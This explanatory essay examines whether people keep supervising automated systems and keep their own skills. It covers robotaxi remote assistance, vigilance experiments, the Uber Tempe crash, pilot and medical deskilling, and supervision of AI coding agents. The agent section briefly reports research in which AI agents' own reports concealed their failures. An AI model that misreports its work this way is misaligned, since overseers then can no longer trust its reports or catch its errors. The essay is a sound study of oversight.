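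Motional, another robotaxi company, has released figures that come closer to showing a trend. In 2022 about 90% of its remote interactions were about getting past unusual stationary obstacles, and by early 2026 the share was about 6%. Motional attributes this to better lane changing and avoidance, and says it can use agents' decisions as training data for the whole fleet. The software has probably learned to handle these obstacles, but the share alone can't show that it needs less help overall. If there had been 100 interactions per 1,000 miles in 2022, 90 would have been about obstacles and 10 about other things. With the share now at 6%, the total would have fallen by almost 90%, to fewer than 11, if the other kinds had stayed at 10, but it would still be 100 if they had risen to 94.

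Complete data on requests per mile would still not reveal the problem in San Francisco, because a company could halve its average rate every year and still lose control of its cars during one evening of simultaneous requests. Regulators would learn more from the largest number of requests in any ten minutes and the time agents took to answer them. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, has argued that the outage shows the need to regulate remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

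### What a fleet can learn from a failure

People who expect operators to become unnecessary can reply that Waymo fixed the problem quickly, and for every car at once. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they make fewer requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also sets off an internal alert. In the invented example, suppose the update lets a car drive for 20 minutes between requests instead of four. The total then falls from 237 requests a minute to 77, which the original 70 agents can easily handle.

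This argument works well for dark traffic lights, but the next emergency may be different. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, and warns that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze in an earthquake, flood or fire. An update that helps a car cross a dark junction won't help it work out which streets a fire service needs to keep clear.

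The people around the machines may learn more slowly than the machines do. SFMTA says that during an emergency in June 2025, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times without an effective response, and the company dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor. Dispatchers were on hold again during another emergency six months later. Waymo has since promised more training for its hotline staff. Smart Cities Dive reports that legal scholars, including Matthew Wansley of the Cardozo School of Law, have proposed that regulators require robotaxi companies to take part in simulated emergencies. These exercises could expose such weaknesses before a real emergency.

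Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, said in its letter to Markey that when its remote staff are too busy, it can add staff or reduce the number of robotaxis available. If the company acts early enough, this keeps demand within what people can handle, even in an emergency it didn't predict. Removing cars may be harder once traffic has stopped moving.

### When stopping is safe

A vehicle that can stop safely may not need a person to step in quickly. Engineers call this safe state a minimal risk condition, and it usually means the vehicle has pulled off the road or come to a controlled stop. For example, if no remote specialist replies to one of Aurora's trucks, the truck should leave the freeway safely on its own. A person can then take half an hour to reach it and doesn't need a driver's reflexes. For a single vehicle with somewhere to pull over, this is the simple, cheap shutdown that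 Bainbridge recommended.

The power cut shows that the safety of a stop also depends on what surrounds the machine and how many others have stopped. A car stopped at a dark junction may protect its passengers but block an ambulance. A firefighter can move one such car, but hundreds could close an evacuation route. A company that relies on stopping therefore also needs a way to clear stopped vehicles.

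Some other machines, like aircraft in flight, have no safe way to stop. Operators of a nuclear plant can halt the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat and needs cooling long afterwards. An intensive care patient who depends on a ventilator needs it to keep delivering air even if the software that adjusts it fails.

Designers can give a self-learning machine a simpler controller to fall back on, such as fixed settings on a ventilator. This works well if the patient is stable and the fault lies only in the learning software. If the ventilator itself fails, a nurse can squeeze air into the patient's lungs with a hand-held bag while a colleague fetches another machine, but she has to know how to do it and be at the bedside within a minute or two.

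## Whether people keep checking a machine that rarely fails

A nurse can reach for the hand-held bag only after she notices, or an alarm signals, that the ventilator has stopped. Bainbridge doubted that people would keep noticing such failures, partly because Mackworth had found that observers miss more signals the longer they watch. But Mackworth's observers had no machine helping them. From the 1990s, psychologists tested what people do when a machine does most of the checking and their job is to catch what it misses.

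### Steady and varying reliability

In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave non-pilots a simplified flight simulation with three tasks. The participants kept a marker on target with a joystick and managed the fuel in several tanks by hand, while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The system missed some faults, which the participants were supposed to catch. Each person completed four half-hour sessions.

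Some people used a system that caught a constant share of the faults, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For others, the system switched between these two levels every ten minutes. People with the varying system caught about 82% of the faults it missed, while people with the constant system caught only about 33%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues found that when people had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very well, whether or not the reliability varied.

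The participants could spot the faults, but they missed many when they had other tasks and the machine behaved consistently. Rare failures can't explain the result, because even the better system missed about two faults every ten minutes. Ruth has to step in for her adaptive controller twice a year, so applying the 33% figure to her would be a guess.

In *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman had people monitor automation that failed only once in a half-hour session, either early or late. People who also had other flight tasks were less likely to notice the failure than people who only monitored, and they were less likely to notice a late failure than an early one. However, half an hour is a short time to come to trust a machine.

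Neither experiment directly recorded how much people checked, but Bahner, Hüper and Manzey did in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008). Their 24 participants ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Participants could open the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, and the researchers compared the readings each participant opened with those needed to confirm it. During training, the aid failed for half the participants, while the other half were only told that it might fail.

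People generally opened too few readings to confirm the aid's advice. Those who had experienced failures opened more, though still not always enough. When the aid later gave a false diagnosis, a minority followed it, and they tended to be those who had checked least. Checking too little made a mistake more likely but didn't guarantee one, since a person could still happen to open the reading that exposed the error.

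### Where attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explains these results by how people divide their attention among tasks. When a person has several tasks, one that a machine seems to be handling well is an obvious one to neglect. If nothing goes wrong, she may neglect it further. Noticing a failure can reverse this, which may be why a varying system kept people more alert.

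People can neglect a machine even while looking at it. In a 1997 experiment, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the automated gauges to the centre of the screen, and people still missed failures. In later experiments by Manzey's group in Berlin, some participants opened every reading that contradicted the aid and still followed its wrong advice, apparently without taking the information in. An operator could therefore miss a fault even if the plant's records showed that she had opened all the right screens.

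In this account, automation complacency and automation bias are overlapping effects of attention. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) demonstrated automation bias in another simulated flight experiment. When an automated aid failed to point out certain events, the people using it responded to only 59% of them, although their instruments still showed everything they needed. People who had only the instruments responded correctly to 97% of the same events.

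Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts are also susceptible to complacency. In one experiment they reviewed, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave air traffic controllers an aid that predicted when aircraft would come too close together. When the aid missed a conflict, the controllers were worse at detecting it than they had been without the aid, and their eye movements suggested they were paying less attention to the radar.

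More recent work shows that experience helps people resist a machine's bad advice but doesn't fully protect them. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, the most experienced radiologists classified about 82% of scans correctly, and the least experienced about 80%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to about 46% and 20%.

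The review also finds that simple practice doesn't remove complacency, that instructions don't prevent automation bias, and that teams can fall into it too. Bahner and colleagues' results are consistent with this, because the training that helped in their study included failures. Ordinary practice with a good machine mostly gives people more reasons to trust it. Accountability may work better than instructions. In a separate experiment from 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer of these errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

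### How much checking is enough

Moray and Inagaki raised a more basic objection in *Attention and complacency* (2000). A person with other work to do can't watch one gauge all the time, so even the best possible operator will miss some failures. If a fault shows on a gauge for ten seconds and an operator looks at it every 30 seconds, she will see about a third of such faults. The missed faults alone don't show whether she should have looked more often or whether that would have meant neglecting something more important. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes Moray and Inagaki as warning that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be "the fault of poor systems design".

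Their objection requires a standard for the right amount of checking. A simple case gives one. Suppose Ruth makes f checks an hour, and each check costs c in time taken from other work. Failures occur at a rate of λ per hour, and each causes a loss of L for every hour that nobody detects it. Her checks are 1/f hours apart. A failure is equally likely to start at any moment between two checks, so on average it lasts half that interval, 1/(2f) hours, before she finds it. The total cost per hour is therefore

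C = cf + λL/(2f)

More frequent checks raise the first term and lower the second. The total is lowest when the cost of another check just equals the loss it prevents, which happens when c = λL/(2f²). Solving for f gives the best rate of checking:

f = √(λL/2c)

Say a check costs $1 and an undetected failure costs $200 an hour. If the controller fails once every 100 hours, Ruth should check it once an hour. If a better controller fails once every 10,000 hours, she should check it every ten hours. Failures are a hundred times rarer, but she should check only ten times less often. The table gives the better controller's costs in dollars per hour.

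| How often Ruth checks | Cost of checking | Expected loss from failures | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every hour | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| Every 10 hours | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Every 100 hours | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

Ruth would be complacent if she reduced her checks in proportion to the failures. She would then check only every 100 hours, and the total cost would be about five times the minimum. If she kept checking every hour, she would waste just as much money. Moray and Inagaki called this opposite error scepticism. Accident reports rarely mention it because excessive checking seldom causes an accident.

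Even if Ruth checks at the best rate, each failure of the better controller lasts five hours on average before she finds it, compared with half an hour for the old one. An investigator who examined only one such failure might conclude that she had been careless, but over a year the plant would lose much less than it did with the old controller.

In practice, Ruth has to estimate λ. If the Yokkaichi controller ran for 1,000 hours without a failure, the 3/T rule would still allow a rate of about three failures per 1,000 hours, and at that rate she should check about every two hours. She can therefore reduce her checking only gradually as failure-free hours accumulate, and she may have to start counting again after a software update. The person who bears the burden of checking may also not be the one who suffers the loss, which is why firms struggle to pay people to check.

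The formula also assumes that losses build up steadily and that each check reveals any failure. An hourly check is almost useless if the reactor can overheat in four minutes.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied the same kind of reasoning to data from earlier experiments. It assigned costs to the way people divided their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. People with steady, highly reliable automation monitored inefficiently but improved over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency. In this model, the best pattern of looking did not depend on how reliable the automation was. Under the square-root formula, however, people in the 1993 experiment should have checked the less reliable system nearly twice as often as the better one, because it missed 3.5 times as many faults. The right amount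 of checking evidently depends on which costs a model includes.

Parasuraman and Manzey accepted part of the objection. Their definition of complacency requires monitoring to fall below some standard or optimum and observably affect performance. Bahner and colleagues had such a standard, the readings a person needed to confirm each diagnosis. But confirming every diagnosis completely could be excessive if the aid is nearly always right and checking takes time from other work. The experiments show fairly convincingly that people check a steady machine less and catch fewer of its failures, but most of them don't show that people would have done better overall by checking more.

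### Complacency as a label

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, objected to the concept of complacency itself. They argued that it replaces one label with another instead of breaking the behaviour down into things that researchers can measure, that people apply it to situations far from the original research, and that claims about it cannot be disproved. For example, an investigator might say that an operator missed an alarm because she was complacent, and then cite the missed alarm as proof of her complacency.

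Aerossurance reports that Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch studied accidents and near misses involving track workers dating back to 2005, and found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of them. Aerossurance notes that some of those classifications may have used complacency as a convenient label. After a near miss near Doncaster in 2015, the track workers involved agreed that complacency had played a part. They had walked back along the track safely that morning with trains running, so they did the same after lunch. Knowing what they learned from the first walk is more useful than calling them complacent, because it suggests what to change. The case involved no automation, which also shows how far use of the word has spread.

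Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, proposed in 2012 that investigators instead ask whether people had perceived a risk and whether they had been willing to accept it. Someone who doesn't know that a controller can fail needs information, but that won't help someone who knows and considers the risk worth taking. The people who knowingly accept a risk also include the operator who has good reasons for checking every ten hours.

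Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to Dekker and Hollnagel in 2008, mainly to defend the related concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that a large body of evidence supports these concepts and that researchers can use them to make predictions. The complacency experiments support a similar defence of complacency as a concept. Researchers can predict that people will miss more failures when reliability is steady and they have other tasks, and the 1993 experiment could have proved that wrong. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) reproduced several of the main findings with a computer model based on simple connected units, including the effects of varying reliability, of task complexity and of returning control to the operator from time to time. The model doesn't prove that people work the same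 way, but it offers a possible mechanism for complacency, which Dekker and Hollnagel considered only a name.

The charge of relabelling is therefore stronger against accident reports than against the experiments, where researchers vary the conditions and measure what happens. Hollnagel and Dekker later extended their criticism, in *The ironies of human factors* (2024), to the habit of treating people as components of a work system. Someone who thinks of Ruth as a faulty sensor will want to repair or replace her, and may never ask what else the company expects her to do during a shift.

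### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A test operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board found failures by the software, the operator and the company (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

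The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 miles per hour. But it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the earlier positions it needed to predict her path. When it identified the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it did not brake for one second because Uber had added a delay to prevent unnecessary emergency stops. It warned the operator 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving.

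According to the NTSB, the operator had been at work for about 19 minutes. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* quotes the NTSB as saying she was looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video. She looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg and braked only after the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

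The board gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone, and called such prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It also named the conditions that allowed it. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one less than five months earlier, as Fortune notes. The company had no standalone safety division and rarely reviewed video of its operators, though it could. The board listed poor supervision of operators and a lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

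Moray and Inagaki's objection is weak here. At that speed, a software error in a car can kill someone within seconds, so the right amount of checking was close to continuous, and checking was the operator's whole job.

Uber's software failed fairly often. The New York Times reported shortly after the crash that the company's cars in Arizona were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between human interventions. Frequent interventions don't guarantee attention, because most miles still pass without trouble and watching an empty road at night is duller than looking at a phone. As in the 1993 experiment, a person may stop watching a machine that fails fairly often if it fails at a steady rate. But a single crash can't establish why the operator looked away, since people also use their phones in cars without automation.

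### Drivers of partly automated cars

Many drivers now do a milder version of the test operator's job. A partly automated car steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead, but the driver must watch the road and stay ready to act. IIHS reported in September 2024 that volunteers using Volvo's system were more likely to look at phones, eat or do other things than when they drove without it.

Its companion study followed 14 people who drove about 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot and received 3,858 warnings to pay attention. With experience, the drivers responded faster, so fewer warnings escalated. They may have become more attentive, or just learned to stop the warnings before going back to what they were doing. We can't tell which from the number of warnings, because a driver can keep a hand on the wheel while thinking about something else, much as some of the Berlin participants opened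 readings without taking them in.

These studies measured behaviour on real roads for weeks, so they are better evidence about everyday use than a half-hour simulation. They can't show how many system failures the drivers would have missed, because dangerous failures were too rare to count and nobody could ethically stage them in traffic.

### People who supervise AI agents

AI agents provide more data, because their developers can record approvals and interruptions across many users. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic described how people use its programming agent, Claude Code. Users can approve each action or let the agent always act without asking. New users chose full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

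Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns (a turn being the work done between two instructions), compared with about 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Part of the rise comes from how approval works, because users asked to approve each action can refuse a bad one, while those who have switched approval off have to interrupt. Still, users who had grown so complacent that they stopped watching wouldn't interrupt at all.

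The figures don't show how many errors people missed in the other 91% of turns. People may interrupt because they have changed their minds, and those who stay for 750 sessions may have been better at supervising the agent from the start. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that people can safely give its agents more freedom.

Refusals are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic said in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approve 93% of the agent's requests for permission. At that rate, they would refuse 70 out of 1,000 requests. If those 70 were the only bad requests, the users' checking was perfect, but if they also approved another 70 bad ones, they caught only half. To solve this problem, which Moray and Inagaki also raised, researchers would need to know which requests deserved refusal. They could, for example, plant harmless errors, count how many users catch, and compare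 new and experienced users at the same error rate.

Agents are also running for longer without human involvement. Anthropic reports that the longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, though the median turn was still about 45 seconds. If a user looks only at the end of a 45-minute run, an early mistake may already have affected everything after it, so losses may not build up as steadily as the square-root formula assumes.

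Mitchell and colleagues describe programmers who save effort by using easier checks. Some treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct once it passes its tests. In the formula, a lower c justifies more frequent checking, but only if the check reveals the failure. If each check has a 50% chance of revealing it, the average delay triples, from half an interval to one and a half. If the tests never exercise the faulty part of the code, running them every minute won't find the fault. Reading the agent's own report may not help either, since Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' reports concealed failures.

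Careless approval could also affect the machine. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces poor oversight. A programmer who approves a bad change out of habit could help train the next version of the agent to treat such changes as acceptable.

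## Whether people lose skills they already have

A programmer who spots a bad change still has to know how to fix it, and an operator who notices an overheating reactor still has to cool it. Bainbridge expected experienced people to lose such abilities when a machine did the work for them. The evidence for this is more convincing when a study compares them with people who kept working by hand and tests both groups before the machine arrives as well as afterwards. Few studies do this, and the best-designed experiments last about a quarter of an hour. Most of the evidence that covers months or years compares different people or different periods, so something other than lack of practice may explain the results.

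### How fast an unused skill fades

Psychologists have studied forgetting for over a century, usually without any automation involved. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled results from 53 articles. In a typical study, people learned a task, took a test, and took another after a period without practice. The review measures the loss between the two tests in standard deviations. After a loss of one standard deviation, someone who started in the middle of the group would score higher than only about 16% of the group's original scores.

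| Time without practice | Average loss | Number of results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less than a day | none | 3 |
| 1 to 7 days | 1.01 | 89 |
| 8 to 14 days | 1.52 | 13 |
| 15 to 28 days | 0.93 | 19 |
| 29 to 90 days | 0.65 | 33 |
| 91 to 180 days | 1.39 | 7 |
| 181 to 365 days | 1.03 | 11 |
| More than a year | 1.27 | 3 |

The review is good evidence that unused skills fade, but poor evidence of how fast. Each row of its table covers different tasks and different people, so a row with many easily forgotten tasks makes forgetting look rapid over that period. As a result, the table seems to show that people forget less in two months than in a week, which can't be right. Half of the results come from the first week, and only three come from periods of more than a year. The abstract also puts the loss after a year at 1.4, while the table gives 1.27.

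It is more useful for showing which skills fade most. The average loss was 1.15 for cognitive tasks, such as problem solving, and 0.75 for physical ones. The average loss was 1.00 when researchers scored accuracy but only 0.32 when they scored speed. If the same held for Ruth, her ability to diagnose a fault would fade before her feel for the valve, and she might act almost as promptly as before but make more mistakes.

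Arthur and colleagues left out studies in which people rehearsed the task in their heads, although earlier research had found that such rehearsal helps, especially with cognitive tasks. An operator who regularly asks herself what she would do next may therefore lose less of her diagnostic skill than people did in these studies. However, people lost 2.07 on average when the conditions changed between the first test and the second, compared with 0.94 when they stayed the same. The larger figure is based on only four results, but it may be more relevant to a real emergency, which is unlikely to resemble the training room.

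*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) repeated the analysis for skills that involve physical movement. Among studies published before 1999, the average loss of accuracy in the first week was 0.13, compared with 1.01 in the older review. Much of the rapid early forgetting in the older review may therefore have come from tasks that depend more on remembered facts.

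Tatel then added later studies, many of which tested people after longer gaps. Each month without use increased the loss by about 0.08 for accuracy and 0.06 for speed, so the predicted loss of accuracy is 0.72 after six months and 1.18 after a year. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) draws on nearly the same studies, so it is not an independent check. It estimates that people lose half of the accuracy they gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed after about 13 months.

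These half-lives are worrying for anyone who relies on rare emergency skills. Tatel cites a study in which only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in those skills. But the same figures shouldn't be applied to Ruth. In most of the research, people had learned a task fairly recently and then stopped doing it altogether, whereas Ruth corrected her valve hundreds of times a year before the new controllers arrived. Practice beyond basic competence, which psychologists call overlearning, appears to slow forgetting. Arthur and colleagues couldn't measure this effect well because only 30 of their results included information about overlearning.

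Results also vary widely around these averages. In Tatel's analysis, the length of the gap explained only about 14% of the variation between studies in accuracy and about 5% in speed. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a review of research relevant to workplaces, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 and no clear straight-line relationship between the loss and the length of disuse. Testing Ruth would be a better guide to how often she needs a refresher than any general forgetting curve.

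### What pilots keep and what they lose

Airline pilots are a better comparison for Ruth because they are experienced, supervise automation for most of a flight, and have to be able to fly without it.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and took away their automation in stages. With the autopilot off, the pilots flew by hand but followed a computer's steering instructions. Then the researchers removed those instructions, and the pilots had to work out their course from the instruments. In the last stage all the automation was off, and the pilots had to keep track in their heads of where they were and where they should be going.

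Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that the pilots still scanned their instruments and controlled the aircraft well, even those who said they seldom practised. The pilots had more trouble with cognitive work, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that the more worrying problems appeared in this work, and that building and updating the mental picture it requires is "flat-out intellectual work".

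This pattern matches the difference between physical and cognitive tasks in the 1998 review. Casner and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people kept their control skills after four months of inactivity but not their cognitive skills. They suggest that whether pilots keep their cognitive skills may depend on how actively they stay engaged while the automation is flying. If so, Ruth could practise diagnosis on a quiet night by predicting what the controller will do next and working out why when it does something else, though she couldn't practise moving the valve this way.

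Two other studies are less reassuring about hand-flying. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) measured how pilots moved the controls as well as how far the aircraft strayed from its path, because a pilot may stay on the path only by correcting constantly. They found that performance was related to recent flying experience. In Ebbatson's related research, hand-flying in the weeks before the test mattered more than total experience.

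*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) compared captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. The pilots flew an approach by hand, using instrument needles that show how far the aircraft is from the correct path to the runway. Long-haul pilots strayed further from that path, and fleet type predicted performance better than any other factor in the study. Recent practice predicted performance much better than total flying hours or time since flight school.

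Flying hours are a poor measure of landing practice. A pilot who flies 80 hours a month in eight-hour flights is on board for ten landings and shares them with the rest of the crew. The same 80 hours in 90-minute flights include about 53 landings. A long-haul pilot may therefore log many hours but have little recent experience of landing.

A pilot's hand-flying can become less precise for years before it is inadequate, so Casner's pilots could have lost some skill and still flown acceptably. Suppose the largest acceptable deviation on an approach is 1.0, and a pilot who lands by hand every day strays by 0.3 while one who does so twice a month strays by 0.6. An examiner would pass both, but a researcher comparing them would find a clear relationship between practice and precision.

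Some pilots may already have lost more skill than they can spare. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) found that airline pilots performed below the standard for an airline transport licence when they flew by their basic instruments. The pilots also rated their own skills higher than their performance justified.

The fleet comparison is fairly close to a proper test of Bainbridge's claim, and its result supports her on manual skill. But the two groups also flew different aircraft and may have differed in age or fatigue, and nobody had tested them before they joined their fleets. These studies are better evidence that current skill is correlated with recent practice than of how much skill any particular pilot has lost.

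### Colonoscopy in Poland

The most discussed medical evidence is a 2025 study of Polish endoscopists by Budzyń and colleagues. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI system in the study marked possible adenomas in the camera's images as the doctor worked.

Each doctor had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), the doctors had the AI system on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months afterwards. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of about a fifth.

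This evidence is unusually direct because it concerns experts doing real work without their machine. But the study did not randomly assign patients to unaided examinations. Margondai and colleagues report critics' objection that the patients examined before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect how many adenomas a doctor will find. If a clinic tended to use AI for higher-risk patients, the detection rate in its unaided procedures would fall even if its doctors were as skilled as before.

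An example with invented figures shows how much the mix of patients would have to change to explain the fall. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 40% of high-risk patients and 20% of everyone else. If 42% of patients are high-risk, the overall detection rate is 28.4%. For the rate to fall to 22.4% with no change in skill, the high-risk share would have to drop to 12%. A clinic would probably notice a change that large, but a drop to 27% would account for half of the fall. If the difference in risk between the groups were smaller, the same change in patients would explain less.

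The critics also point out that the study didn't report withdrawal times. Doctors do most of their searching as they slowly pull the camera back, so someone who hurries will probably find less. If the doctors had started to hurry, they could have recovered by slowing down. Only 19 doctors took part, so a change in a few of them could have moved the average a lot.

Two other measures didn't fall significantly: the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths. Margondai and colleagues consider this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The first result is harder to explain if skill did decline, because that measure counts every adenoma instead of stopping at one per patient. Advanced growths are rarer, so a study can easily miss a real decline in their detection.

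A 2023 trial by Ladabaum and colleagues found that similar AI assistance didn't improve detection. Doctors might still come to depend on it, because someone who believes a machine is helping can search less carefully, whether or not it is.

Budzyń and colleagues suggested that regular exposure to such tools can make doctors less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without them. If so, the drop came more from reduced attention and effort than from forgotten skill. The timing also fits this explanation. Habits of attention can change in weeks, but a drop of a fifth would be surprisingly fast for skill decay in doctors who had long experience, kept doing unaided procedures and had used the tool for only a few months.

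Missing an adenoma is just as bad for the patient whether the doctor has lost skill or stopped looking carefully, but the remedies differ, since a doctor who has stopped looking carefully may not need retraining. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, says more studies are needed to confirm the effect. A convincing study would randomly assign doctors to receive the tool, then test both groups without it on similar patients and record how long the doctors searched.

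### An accounting firm after more than ten years

The clearest example of skill loss over a much longer period is a group of accountants who had used an automated accounting system continuously for more than a decade. By the time their firm lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to a 2018 study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, as reported in Scientific American.

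This was very close to a manual takeover, because the accountants lost the software and still had to do the same work. The software followed fixed rules and didn't learn from data, so the case also shows that rule-based software can cause skill loss if it does a task for long enough. The skill was almost entirely cognitive. An accountant has to know which rule applies to an item, what information the rule requires and how the result affects the other accounts, and someone who only reads finished figures practises none of this.

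The study covered a single firm, so it can't show how common the problem is, and it had no comparison group of similar accountants who had kept working by hand. After so long, it is also hard to separate what individuals forgot from what the organisation lost through staff changes and out-of-date instructions. That distinction matters for deciding whom to retrain, but it matters less when the software disappears, because the company can't do the work in either case.

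Research on everyday navigation provides some evidence from repeated tests of the same people. Margondai and colleagues cite a study by Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) in which habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, and their memory declined more steeply over three years. People with a poor sense of direction may be more inclined to use satellite navigation, which could explain the initial difference. This explains the steeper decline less well, although people whose memory is already failing may also rely on satellite navigation more.

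As counterevidence, Margondai and colleagues cite a review of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, which found that people who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This is weak evidence against deskilling, because healthier people may find new technology easier to take up. A person can also keep a sound memory into old age and still forget how to find her way across town or prepare accounts.

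### What happens when AI disappears after ten minutes

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 American participants. The researchers chose at random who would use AI, so they could rule out many of these alternative explanations. Each experiment lasted about 15 minutes and used skills that most adults already have.

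In the first experiment, people worked through 12 fraction problems of increasing difficulty. Some could use a sidebar to ask a GPT-5-based AI assistant that already had the answer to each problem. The others worked alone. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone tried the same three further problems. Those who had used AI solved 57% of them and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

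The researchers' exclusion rule probably exaggerated this difference. It removed anyone who had failed to solve at least three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass that test without understanding fractions. The rule therefore removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, which left more weak participants in the AI group.

The second experiment corrected this by testing everyone on three easy fraction problems before the AI appeared. It also gave the other group a sidebar of worked solutions they had already seen, and removed it at the same point as the AI. The difference shrank to six percentage points, 71% against 77%, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The result was similar among people who had answered all three easy questions correctly, at 78% against 85%. The AI group again skipped more problems, 10% against 7%, but that difference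 could easily be due to chance.

The third experiment used reading comprehension. After one practice question, people answered five questions about pairs of short texts, with or without AI, and then three more unaided. On the unaided questions, the solve rate was 0.76 for those who had used AI and 0.89 for those who hadn't. Former AI users skipped 8% of the questions and the others 1%. Only 168 people remained in this analysis, so the size of the difference is uncertain. When the researchers removed the two weakest performers from the AI group to even up the numbers, the solve rates were 0.78 and 0.89.

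### Lost skill or lost persistence

The experiments show that people did worse after using AI, but it is doubtful that they lost a skill, because people don't forget a skill such as reading in ten minutes.

Liu and colleagues argue that people became less persistent. Wrong answers carried no penalty and pay didn't depend on the score, so someone who skipped a problem had chosen not to try it. Because a skipped problem also counts as unsolved, the published averages show roughly how much of the difference came from giving up:

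| Experiment | Earlier help | Solved | Skipped | Answered wrongly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions, first | AI | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| Fractions, first | None | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| Fractions, second | AI | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| Fractions, second | None | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| Reading | AI | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| Reading | None | 89% | 1% | 10% |

In each experiment, about half of the difference came from more skipping and half from more wrong answers. The split for reading is approximate because the researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

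The extra wrong answers don't necessarily mean that people had lost skill either. Someone who has stopped caring may type a careless answer instead of pressing "skip". For the fractions, a simpler explanation is that the people without AI had just practised. They had worked through 11 or 12 problems by hand and seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. One of the three final problems was an exact repeat of an earlier one, which people who had copied the answer from the AI had never worked out themselves.

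The scores before and after support this reading. In the second experiment, the group without AI solved about the same share of problems at the end as in the initial test, although the final problems were harder. Practice presumably made up for the extra difficulty. Among people who had used AI to get answers, the share solved fell by 11 percentage points. Harder problems and less practice could explain that drop without any loss of skill.

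Missed practice explains the reading result less well, because five questions can't teach adults much about reading. Answering them may teach people how this sort of question works, but the jump in skipping points more towards motivation. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's idea of how long a task should take, so ordinary effort starts to feel excessive. They also suggest that people who don't struggle with a problem never find out that they could have solved it.

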